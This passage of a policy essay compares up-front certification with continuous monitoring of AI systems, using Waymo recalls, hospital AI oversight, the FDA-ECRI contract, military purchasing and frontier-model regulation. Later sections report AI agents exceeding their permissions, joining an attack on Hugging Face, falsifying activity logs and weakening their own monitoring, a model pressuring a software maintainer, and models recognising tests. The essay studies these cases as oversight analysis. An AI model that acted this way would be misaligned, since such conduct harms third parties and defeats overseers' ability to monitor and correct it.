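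Despite the changes, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided on a recall. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says the company began installing new software on 16 June and returning to the freeways on 25 June. The software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and slow the car down when it might be in one.

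The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the department wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country.

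Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no fix, so it kept its cars off the freeways. The other concerned cars that did not respond properly to police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed the update for it on 6 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company says nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and there were no collisions.

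Monitoring caught this fault before anyone was hurt, and taking the cars off the freeways removed the danger each time. But the June software repair did not last, and luck may be part of the reason no construction workers were hurt. In May, Waymo restricted its cars within a day. In the autumn, the nationwide halt came more than a month after the first of the new incidents, and only after a regulator had stepped in. The regulator could act quickly because Waymo needed its permit to operate, so the process of correcting the fault worked better with an outside authority than it would have without one.

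A second Waymo fault raises more doubt about whether the company's corrections work. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. When Waymo filed the report in December 2025, it said all the affected cars had already received new software. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents now under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. The regulator opened that review on 9 November 2026 and has not yet decided whether the repair was adequate. The correction time in the harm formula runs until the fault is gone, even if the company installs an update earlier. If the repair fell short, the correction time here is already more than a year.

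Waymo's overall record is nevertheless very good. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent less common. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but from crash reports that it must file with the regulator and that other researchers can examine. The human figures exclude freeways, so the comparison can't show how safe the cars were there.

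The closed-lane incidents don't appear in these figures because nobody crashed. A team that watched only the injury rate would not have learned of the fault until a car hit somebody. Changes in the injury rate also take time to detect. By the rule of 12 extra failures, Waymo would need about 18 million miles to notice that its rate of injury crashes had doubled. The fleet's total rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March (Quartz, 2026) to 271 million three months later, so driving 18 million miles would take about a month. Serious crashes are far rarer, with only about three in the 271 million miles, so detecting a doubling in their rate would take more than a billion miles, or over five years at the same pace.

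## What each model demands of developers, users and regulators

Waymo can detect a doubling of its injury-crash rate within about a month because its cars drive millions of miles a week. Its engineers can change the software, and regulators can take its cars off the road. A small hospital that rents its triage software has few cases, no access to the code and perhaps one radiologist on duty at night. Certification requires less of the hospital than continuous convergence does, but it depends on assessors who are competent, independent and willing to reject a system. The table lists what each model requires.

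| Model | What it needs | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Agreed standards | Two assessors reach different verdicts on the same product |
| Certification | Competent and independent assessors | The maker in effect approves its own product |
| Certification | Test data that the maker has not seen | The maker tunes the product to the test |
| Certification | Strict version control | Nobody can tell whether the certificate covers the version in use |
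| Certification | Power to refuse or withdraw approval | The maker can ignore a bad result |
| Continuous convergence | An agreed acceptable range | Every bad result starts an argument about whether it matters |
| Continuous convergence | Measurement in use | Faults continue unnoticed |
| Continuous convergence | Known outcomes | The team counts the system's answers without learning which were right |
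| Continuous convergence | Staff on call | A fault that appears on Friday night lasts until Monday |
| Continuous convergence | A fallback | Switching the system off does more harm than leaving it on |
| Continuous convergence | Somebody with authority to stop the system | Everybody waits for somebody else |
| Continuous convergence | Honest reporting to outsiders | Other users run into the same fault |

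Both models need version control, so that a team can return to an earlier version, and test cases with known outcomes, so that an assessor can score the results. Evidence about what happens to patients is scarce under both. A test on stored scans can show that triage software finds bleeds, but not that patients recover better because of it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial register and the medical literature for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. Only 34 had a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and only three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

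### What hospitals check

The latest national figures on whether American hospitals check their AI tools are from 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses hospitals' answers to an American Hospital Association survey about predictive AI, such as software that scores a patient's risk of sepsis. Of the hospitals surveyed, 71 per cent used predictive AI in their electronic records. The table gives the percentage of those hospitals that had made each kind of check on data from their own hospital or health system. The last two columns compare independent hospitals with those in multi-hospital groups.

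| Check | At least a few models | All or most models | Did not know | Independent hospitals, all or most models | Group members, all or most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82 | 71 | 15 | 41 | 76 |
| Bias | 74 | 57 | 21 | 31 | 62 |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79 | 58 | 18 | 38 | 62 |

Very few hospitals said they made no checks at all. Most of those that did not report monitoring said they did not know whether it took place, even though the survey asked for an answer from the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person can't say whether anybody monitors a model, there may well be nobody to receive an alert about it.

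The figures probably overstate how much testing and monitoring hospitals do. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and they were describing their own conduct. "Monitoring" could mean a weekly count of errors or a single review a year after launch. A hospital could also answer yes because another hospital in its group had tested the model. The sepsis model needed very different alarm thresholds at Michigan and Emory, so a test at one hospital can be a poor guide to how a model will perform at another.

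Since then hospitals have taken up a kind of AI that is harder to check. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The share using generative tools built into the records system rose from 32 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in 2025. The most common use, at 73 per cent of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. When a sepsis model misses a case, the patient's later illness reveals the mistake, but an allergy left out of a note may go unnoticed until somebody prescribes the wrong drug.

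Hospitals also depend on other companies to correct these tools. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85 per cent used products from outside developers other than their records supplier, and only 29 per cent had developed any of their own. Richwine and colleagues think even the in-house tools were mostly adaptations of commercial models.

A small survey suggests that hospitals know little about the errors their AI systems make. ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that investigates problems with medical technology, asked 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety or compliance, whether they had come across a wrong or misleading AI output in the past year. Thirty-one per cent had, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was too small and selective to give a national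 error rate, but the share who were unsure matters for continuous convergence, which depends on teams recognising errors so that they can correct them.

### Who can take a device offline

Before introducing an AI device, a hospital should decide how staff will detect a failure and who has the authority to act, according to ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), which reports a talk he gave in November, divides that authority into three parts: overriding the device at once, suspending it across a whole unit, and deciding when it is safe to switch it on again.

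Any radiologist could ignore a flag from the triage software or read an unflagged scan first. The senior radiologist on duty could suspend the software for the whole department, including at night. Restarting it might require the department head's approval, after someone has run test scans through the repaired system and checked that it flags the right ones. It makes sense to let more people stop a system than restart it, because a needless stop usually causes some delay, while a premature restart brings the fault back.

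In the 2024 survey, 74 per cent of hospitals said that more than one person or body was accountable for evaluating their predictive AI, and a quarter named four. The most common was a special committee or task force, named by 66 per cent. A committee can choose products and set limits, but it won't meet in the middle of the night to stop a system. A hospital can share responsibility for evaluation and still give one person the power to stop a system, but it has to name that person.

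Schabacker also doubts that a nominal human check gives much protection. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted, but if the doctor only glances at it, the hospital won't know how often doctors catch the software's serious mistakes. The hospital has to say what the doctor should look for and audit whether the check works. It could test this by mixing a few old scans with known errors into a training session and counting how many errors the doctors catch.

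His advice to buyers would also help with certification. He wants suppliers to disclose which patients their data came from, on something like a nutrition label. He also suggests that hospitals ask who else uses the device and whether those places resemble their own. These steps cost little compared with monitoring. A hospital that can't afford a statistician can still write down who is allowed to switch the software off, and practise switching it off.

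### The FDA's contract with ECRI

Regulators have had little independent evidence about AI devices in use. According to ECRI, no central body in US health care tracks how often AI tools give wrong answers or how often those answers reach a patient. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use.

*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of American hospitals will take part, and that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, publish interactive dashboards and write independent evaluations. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months begin only then, the full results will not arrive before spring 2028.

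The project could give the FDA a comparison of the same device in different places, which neither a maker's application nor a single hospital's records can provide. If one brand of scanner makes triage software less accurate, data from 20 hospitals are far more likely to reveal the pattern than data from one. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its problem reporting network, a free and confidential service that dates from 1972. Staff can report a fault there without going through the maker, and ECRI investigates and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

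But hospitals that volunteer for such a project are likely to be the ones that already monitor their tools. The independent hospitals that check least may also have the least time to take part, so the dashboards could make AI devices look safer than they are. The FDA has now authorised more than 1,600 of these devices, and one used at only two participating hospitals will produce too few cases to judge. The published accounts don't describe any power for ECRI to make a company fix a device or a hospital stop using one, so the FDA would have to act on what ECRI finds.

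Methods for monitoring AI devices are also still being developed. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes research on ways to detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and find the causes of a decline in performance. Hospitals worry about who will pay for monitoring. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources. The association's members would bear much of the cost of stricter monitoring, so they have an interest in a narrow rule, but the survey figures for independent hospitals support the point about resources.

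### Buying AI for the US military

A large buyer can set contract terms that no regulator yet requires. The US Department of Defense asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in its 2026 budget, so suppliers have good reason to meet its terms. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the department's purchasing rules specify what officials should ask for.

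Lugo and Davis followed two imaginary programmes through the planning stage of the department's main route for buying software. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, with a human making the final decision. The other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. The comparison let them separate problems specific to AI from problems that any software would have. They rated the guidance for the AI system as explicit, partial or absent on five subjects.

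| Subject | Rating | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplementary documents, which a programme office may overlook |
| Data and the right to use it | Partial | Standards for labelling, and the data that a supplier must hand over for retraining |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
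| Management after purchase | Partial | How to detect drift, when to retrain and what performance is too low |
| Human oversight | Partial | The point at which somebody must review it, and by what criteria |

Only the subject closest to certification has explicit guidance. Under that guidance, officials are meant to monitor a system after they buy it, but it doesn't fully specify which measurements should trigger a decision, so each programme office has to set its own triggers. One office might retrain a targeting model after accuracy falls by two points, while another might wait until soldiers complain.

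The gap in traceability makes the problem worse. If the army can't tell which data and settings produced a release, it may not be able to find out why the system picked a wrong target, or to return with confidence to a version that worked. And if the contract did not secure labelled data, retraining may be impossible even when the trigger for it is met. Even a programme that intends to rely on continuous convergence therefore needs a good deal of work in advance, because the buyer has to settle these matters before signing, while it still has a choice of suppliers.

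The ratings are the judgements of the co-author with experience of defence purchasing, and no second analyst checked them. They cover written policy, so an experienced office may do better than its instructions. Lugo and Davis would add an AI branch to the existing purchasing route rather than create a separate system for buying AI. They would put the missing items into documents that programmes already have to write.

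### Finding enough assessors

Europe made certification a legal duty before it had everything needed to carry it out, and had to postpone the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Assessors can still evaluate a product when a standard is missing, but they have to judge it against the general wording of the law, which two assessors may interpret differently. For biometric systems, missing standards also create more work for notified bodies, because a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied European standards. Shortages of standards and of assessors can therefore make each other worse.

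Auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models takes a wider range of skills. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to understand AI evaluation, safety, security and corporate governance. They suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, because few organisations are likely to have all four kinds of expertise. They also propose accreditation with different grades and specialities, and legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

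Most outside assessments of these companies rely on public information and publicly available products. The lowest of the proposal's four levels of assurance matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for everyone. They want the leading companies to soon reach the second level, where auditors would see more confidential material, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole organisation. This would require more and better auditors, while AI companies are competing for the same experts.

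Continuous auditing won't necessarily reduce the number of people required. Software can repeat a test every night, but a person has to choose the test, investigate a strange result and decide whether an old finding still holds. People also still have to assess management and safety culture in depth, but automation can spare skilled auditors the routine checks.

Scarce assessors can also examine the organisation that uses AI rather than every product it buys. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. According to HIT Consultant (2026), its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, safety performance monitoring, and transparency and training. Such a certificate concerns the hospital's ability to run a correction loop, so updating the triage software doesn't make the certificate obsolete.

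An assessment of a hospital could turn into a check on paperwork, because a hospital can have a committee, a policy and a training course and still fail to notice that its scans have stopped reaching the software. An assessor could test for this by arranging with the hospital to disconnect the software during a quiet hour and timing how long the staff take to react.

### Who controls the evidence

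An assessor can be competent and still depend too much on the company it is assessing. American law lets the FAA authorise employees of an aircraft maker to do some certification work on its behalf. This spares the agency from hiring thousands of specialists, and the maker's engineers usually know the aircraft best. But when the FAA certified the 737 MAX, many of the people checking Boeing's work were Boeing employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a US House committee later obtained, 39 per cent of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

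Boeing also changed the design late. It originally intended its new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers said they did not. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

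Critics of certification can fairly cite the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, but the second also happened because a known problem wasn't corrected in time. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told pilots how to respond if the software went wrong, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA had evidence from real use and the power to ground the fleet, but it acted too late to prevent the second crash.

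Continuous convergence can leave even more of the evidence with the company, because the measurements come from its own systems. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. Until then, the officials responsible for the portal could not investigate the breach or repair the weakness that had let the agent in. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

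The detection delay in such a case depends on who must learn of the fault before it counts as detected. A company may find a fault within hours, correct its system the same day and record a fast, successful correction, but the people affected remain exposed until somebody tells them. An operator that controls the evidence also decides which incidents count as serious, and outsiders can't check that decision if they never learn of the incident.

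Rules can reduce this dependence while leaving the daily work to the operator. A law or contract can require the company to tell the people affected within a set time after it first learns of an incident. The operator can send a copy of its logs to an outside body as it records them, which makes later editing harder to hide. An outsider can also choose the sample of cases for human review, so that a hospital doesn't check mainly the scans that are easy for its software. Outsiders can already use Waymo's compulsory crash reports to examine its safety figures.

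Money can compromise an outside auditor under either model. AI companies now usually grant access to confidential information through private contracts, and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for lenient ones, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company being audited. A long monitoring contract may create more dependence than a single assessment, because an auditor who reports problems partway through could lose the remaining income.

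### Does continuous convergence favour large firms?

Large organisations have an advantage in continuous convergence. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. That is about half the staff of a ten-person firm but a trivial share of one with 10,000 employees. Certification burdens small firms mainly before their first sale, whereas monitoring costs continue for as long as anybody uses the product.

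The hospital survey is consistent with this. In 2024, independent hospitals were much less likely than hospitals in a group to check all or most of their models. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences such as hospital size or records supplier, so it can't show that belonging to a group causes more checking. Research on the 2023 survey, which covered more than 2,400 hospitals, suggested that money could affect whether hospitals evaluate their tools, according to Healthcare Dive.

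Small organisations also take longer to notice that a system has got worse, because they have fewer cases to check, and money can't change that. A team has to check about 580 cases to notice that an error rate has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent. A hospital that scans 1,000 patients a day could check that many within a day, but one that scans ten a day would need 58 days even if it checked every scan.

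A shared monitoring service could help with both problems by employing one team of engineers and statisticians for many hospitals and combining the hospitals' results. Suppose that 20 small hospitals each scan ten patients a day and radiologists check every result immediately. The table compares hospitals that test only their own figures with a service that tests only the combined total. It excludes repair time.

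| Fault | Hospitals work separately | Service looks at the combined total |
|---|---|---|
| A bad update doubles the error rate at all 20 hospitals | 58 days, 232 extra errors in total | 3 days, 12 extra errors in total |
| A new scanner doubles the error rate at one hospital | 58 days, 12 extra errors | More than 2 years, about 170 extra errors |

For a fault that affects every hospital, the service prevents about 220 errors. Each of the 20 hospitals working alone has to see about 12 extra failures before it can be confident that something is wrong, whereas together they need to see those 12 only once. Without the service, the first hospital to notice might still warn the others, but only if it knows who they are and they have agreed to share such news.

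A fault at one hospital is hard to detect in the combined total. If the error rate at one hospital rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the rate across all 20 rises only to 2.1 per cent, and the service would have to check about 171,000 cases to notice. It therefore also has to examine each hospital's figures separately, and it detects a fault at one hospital no faster than that hospital would alone. It also has to set stricter thresholds, because 21 tests (one for each hospital and one for the total) produce more false alarms than one.

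The hospitals must also define errors in the same way. If one counts a bleed as missed when the software doesn't flag it, and another only when a patient comes to harm, their combined figures will be misleading. Agreeing on definitions is a kind of standard-setting, so shared monitoring needs some of the same groundwork as certification.

Public money may fund some of the shared tools. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* describes PRECISE-AI, a US government programme to help hospitals monitor and maintain AI devices automatically. Makers could also provide monitoring and maintenance for their customers, and they would have the most data. But a maker has reasons to blame a bad result on the hospital's scanner, so hospitals should be able to send the same data to someone else.

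A shared service makes continuous convergence affordable for more organisations, but they still need their own staff to act on its warnings. If the service phones a small hospital at night to report that the triage software has stopped flagging bleeds, someone with the authority to suspend the software has to answer and find a radiologist to read the waiting scans.

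## Whether harms that cannot be undone call for approval first

If a small hospital suspends its faulty triage software in time, a radiologist can read the waiting scans and most patients will be no worse off. Even trivial mistakes can be harder to repair than that. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's places and removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately told it to undo this, but it couldn't.

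An agent that makes someone miss a gym class does little harm, but an agent could also delete a company's records or break into a power station's network. Supporters of certification argue that correcting a system after it fails is useful only if the first failure is survivable, visible and reversible. When the first failure might not meet those conditions, they want somebody to approve the system before it is used.

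### The three conditions

A failure is survivable if it leaves people alive, in control of the system and able to benefit from correcting it. It is visible if someone who can act notices and understands it before the harm is complete. It is reversible if people can repair the damage. The table applies these conditions to three kinds of failure.

| Failure | Survivable? | Visible? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
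| Triage software wrongly recommends that a scan can wait | For the hospital and later patients, but perhaps not for this one | Yes, if somebody reads the unflagged scans | Often not for this patient |
| Attackers use AI to disable many companies at once | Probably, though people may die if hospitals lose their systems | Sometimes only after the attackers have what they want | Companies can restore files from backups, but can't make stolen data secret again |
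| People lose control of an advanced model, so that they can no longer stop or correct it | Perhaps not | Perhaps not, if the model behaves well until nobody can stop it | Only if people regain control |

A missed bleed can do permanent damage, but correcting the software still protects the next patient. Correction is useless only when a fault does all its harm before anyone can react. Suppose an uncorrected fault would do its harm evenly over a period *T*, and a team corrects it after a time *D*. The share of the harm that the team prevents is

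1 − *D*/*T*,

or nothing if *D* is longer than *T*. A hospital that takes 49 days to correct a fault that would otherwise have lasted a year prevents 87 per cent of the harm. If the harm is complete within an hour, a team that needs a day prevents none of it.

Visibility requires accurate records and staff who understand their significance. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents in a cybersecurity test were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. According to Lu and Bengio, the staff did not understand how serious this was, and the tests went on until security monitoring led to a wider investigation on 19 July. By then, about 700 agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also found ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. In other cases, agents have weakened their own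 monitoring, which undermines both continuous convergence and any approval that relies on that monitoring.

### Why the most capable models might need approval first

Monitoring an existing model may give no warning of what its successor can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested successive OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both new models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not planted a way in. As recently as April, it had reported the first success by any model on a much easier test, a small and weakly defended network.

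Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. It succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). This result puts its true success rate on this network above 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

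Suppose a company checks its network for intruders once a day, and each check catches any attack then in progress. If every attack lasted 15.4 hours and began at a random time, about 36 per cent would end before the next check.

Real attacks would probably be harder than the test. Zorz notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows defences, and that nobody was responding to the intrusion. A wrong router setting also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. So the result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into every company. But a team that had only watched people use GPT-5.6 Sol could not have known how much better the next model would be at such attacks. Somebody had to test the new model, and it is safer to do that before the public can use it.

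Tests before release can also stop a model from coming out. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported in September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. The decision looks like an improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and a company under more financial pressure might have decided differently.

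### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wants the law to take some of these decisions away from companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for American legislation on the most capable models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main requirements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
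- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

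Amodei's approvals would start earlier than ordinary certification, because a frontier model can do harm while it is still inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did during a test. The wait before a new model helps build its successor would give people time to find faults that the model could otherwise pass on.

Amodei considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already called in September for slower progress, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that he had hoped for an extra year or two. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by only about four months, because researchers would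 carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which Gould and Bostock estimate would add a delay of 37 days if companies kept to it.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though he stresses how uncertain his estimates are. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built the model behind both sets of estimates, so the two sets are not independent. The wait could still be useful if outsiders spent it examining the new AI system. Its value would then depend on what they could find out in 60 days and whether anybody had the power to act on it.

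Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability alone is enough. The three conditions suggest why it might not be, since a court can award damages only if somebody survives to claim them and can show who caused the harm, and money can't undo every kind of loss.

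### Approval without proof of safety

The power to block a model helps only if the assessor can recognise a dangerous one. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them for permission. Westover expects dangerous models to be released anyway, with official approval.

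Deciding model by model may also leave too little time. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. An unreleased model can also do harm, because somebody might steal it, and an auditor can't retrieve a stolen copy by suspending a live certificate.

Westover would rather restrict AI research directly, for example by limiting how much computing power companies use for it or by barring them from doing it with any model less than six months old. A regulator could enforce these limits without deciding whether a particular model was safe, but the limits would also slow work on safe models. Lifland, from the same group, still wants the government to be able to block models. He expects its decisions to be contentious but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risk against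 their own benefit.

### Models that recognise a test

An assessor's evidence is also less useful if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In a July 2026 test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI later replayed the situation with other models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or just better at recognising tests.

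A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI model misbehaves in a share *p* of real situations. It recognises a share *s* of tests and always behaves well in those, so testers see misbehaviour at a rate of only *p*(1 − *s*). After *n* tests without a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives

*p* ≤ 3/(*n*(1 − *s*)).

If the model recognises no tests, 1,000 clean results put its rate of misbehaviour below 0.3 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, the limit rises to 3 per cent, and if it recognises 99 per cent, to 30 per cent. Testers can't work out *s* from the model's remarks alone, because it may recognise a test without saying so.

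A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse elsewhere. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, so a belief that nobody real was involved can't fully explain its attacks. Lu and Bengio describe other tests in which an older Claude model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. They suggest monitoring agents through a one-way copy of their actions, which the agents can't alter and may not notice. This could show whether a model behaves the same way outside tests, but only once it is doing real work.

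The July test also shows that testing before release can itself do harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It then tightened the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how the tests were designed. The institute had to correct its own system before it could safely go on assessing other people's, and by October it could resume most of its testing.

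### Retraining until the checks find nothing

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a correction loop before release, while the developer still controls the model. The developer trains a model and then checks it in many ways, such as by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a check finds signs of misalignment, meaning that the model has aims its developer did not intend, the developer looks for the likely cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again.

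The loop ends when the checks find no problems, or when the developer concludes from repeated failures that the plan isn't working. Monitoring continues after release, and a serious warning sign leads to retraining. This is continuous convergence, except that most corrections happen before release.

The essay rests on two hypotheses: that the loop will end after fairly few rounds, and that a model which passes is then very likely to be safe. The second depends on how hard it is to produce a safe model in the first place. Suppose each attempt has a chance *a* of producing a safe model, which always passes, and an unsafe model has a chance *e* of getting past all the checks. If the developer retrains until a model passes, the chance that this model is unsafe is

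(1 − *a*)*e* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*).

The table assumes that the checks catch 99 per cent of unsafe models, so *e* is 1 per cent.

| Chance that an attempt produces a safe model | Average number of attempts | Chance that the model that passes is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 | 8 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 50 | 50 per cent |

A model that passes on the second attempt is more reassuring than one that passes on the fiftieth, even though both passed the same checks.

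This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that retraining never makes the checks less effective. But each round favours whatever passes the checks, whether the developer has removed the problem or only hidden it. Reusing test cases carries the same risk, as in Feng and colleagues' simulation. Anthropic's essay acknowledges the danger and includes a guess, not based on measurements, that a developer with excellent versions of all the checks might run the loop thousands of times without much damage, while one with only two or three might fail after a handful of rounds.

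How many unsafe models the checks catch depends on whether the checks are independent. If six independent checks each miss half of all unsafe models, only one unsafe model in 64 gets past all six, but if all six miss the same half, that half gets through. The essay proposes that researchers who know every check try to build a dangerous model that passes. If they succeed, the checks are inadequate, but if they fail, this is only weak evidence of safety, because they may not have thought of the right trick. A developer could also reserve one check for the final decision and never retrain the model in response to it.

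The essay covers models roughly as capable as human experts, and predicts that both hypotheses will become less reliable once models reason much better than people. Amodei now writes that AI is overtaking human abilities in one field after another, so the method may not stay useful for long.

### Can engineers certify what they cannot specify?

Anthropic's essay accepts that aligning a model will involve a lot of trial and error, and contrasts this with aerospace engineering, where people understand what they build much better. Some AI safety researchers doubt that aerospace methods can transfer to AI. Engineers who design a temperature sensor for a spacecraft can specify exactly what it should do, such as report the temperature every second to within half a degree in any conditions it will meet. They also understand the sensor well enough to predict its test results, so when a result surprises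 them, they know they have missed something.

Nobody could write a comparable specification for an AI system that founds and runs a company. Its owners would want it to find opportunities they had not thought of, so they could not list the right decisions in advance.

It may be easier to specify what the system must not do. Laws do this for people, and safety engineers routinely start from the accidents they want to prevent. But showing that a model will obey a rule like "do not break the law" is much harder than writing the rule. Developers don't understand their models well enough to predict how they will behave in circumstances unlike the tests, and testers can't safely reproduce the most important circumstances, in which a model could escape human control.

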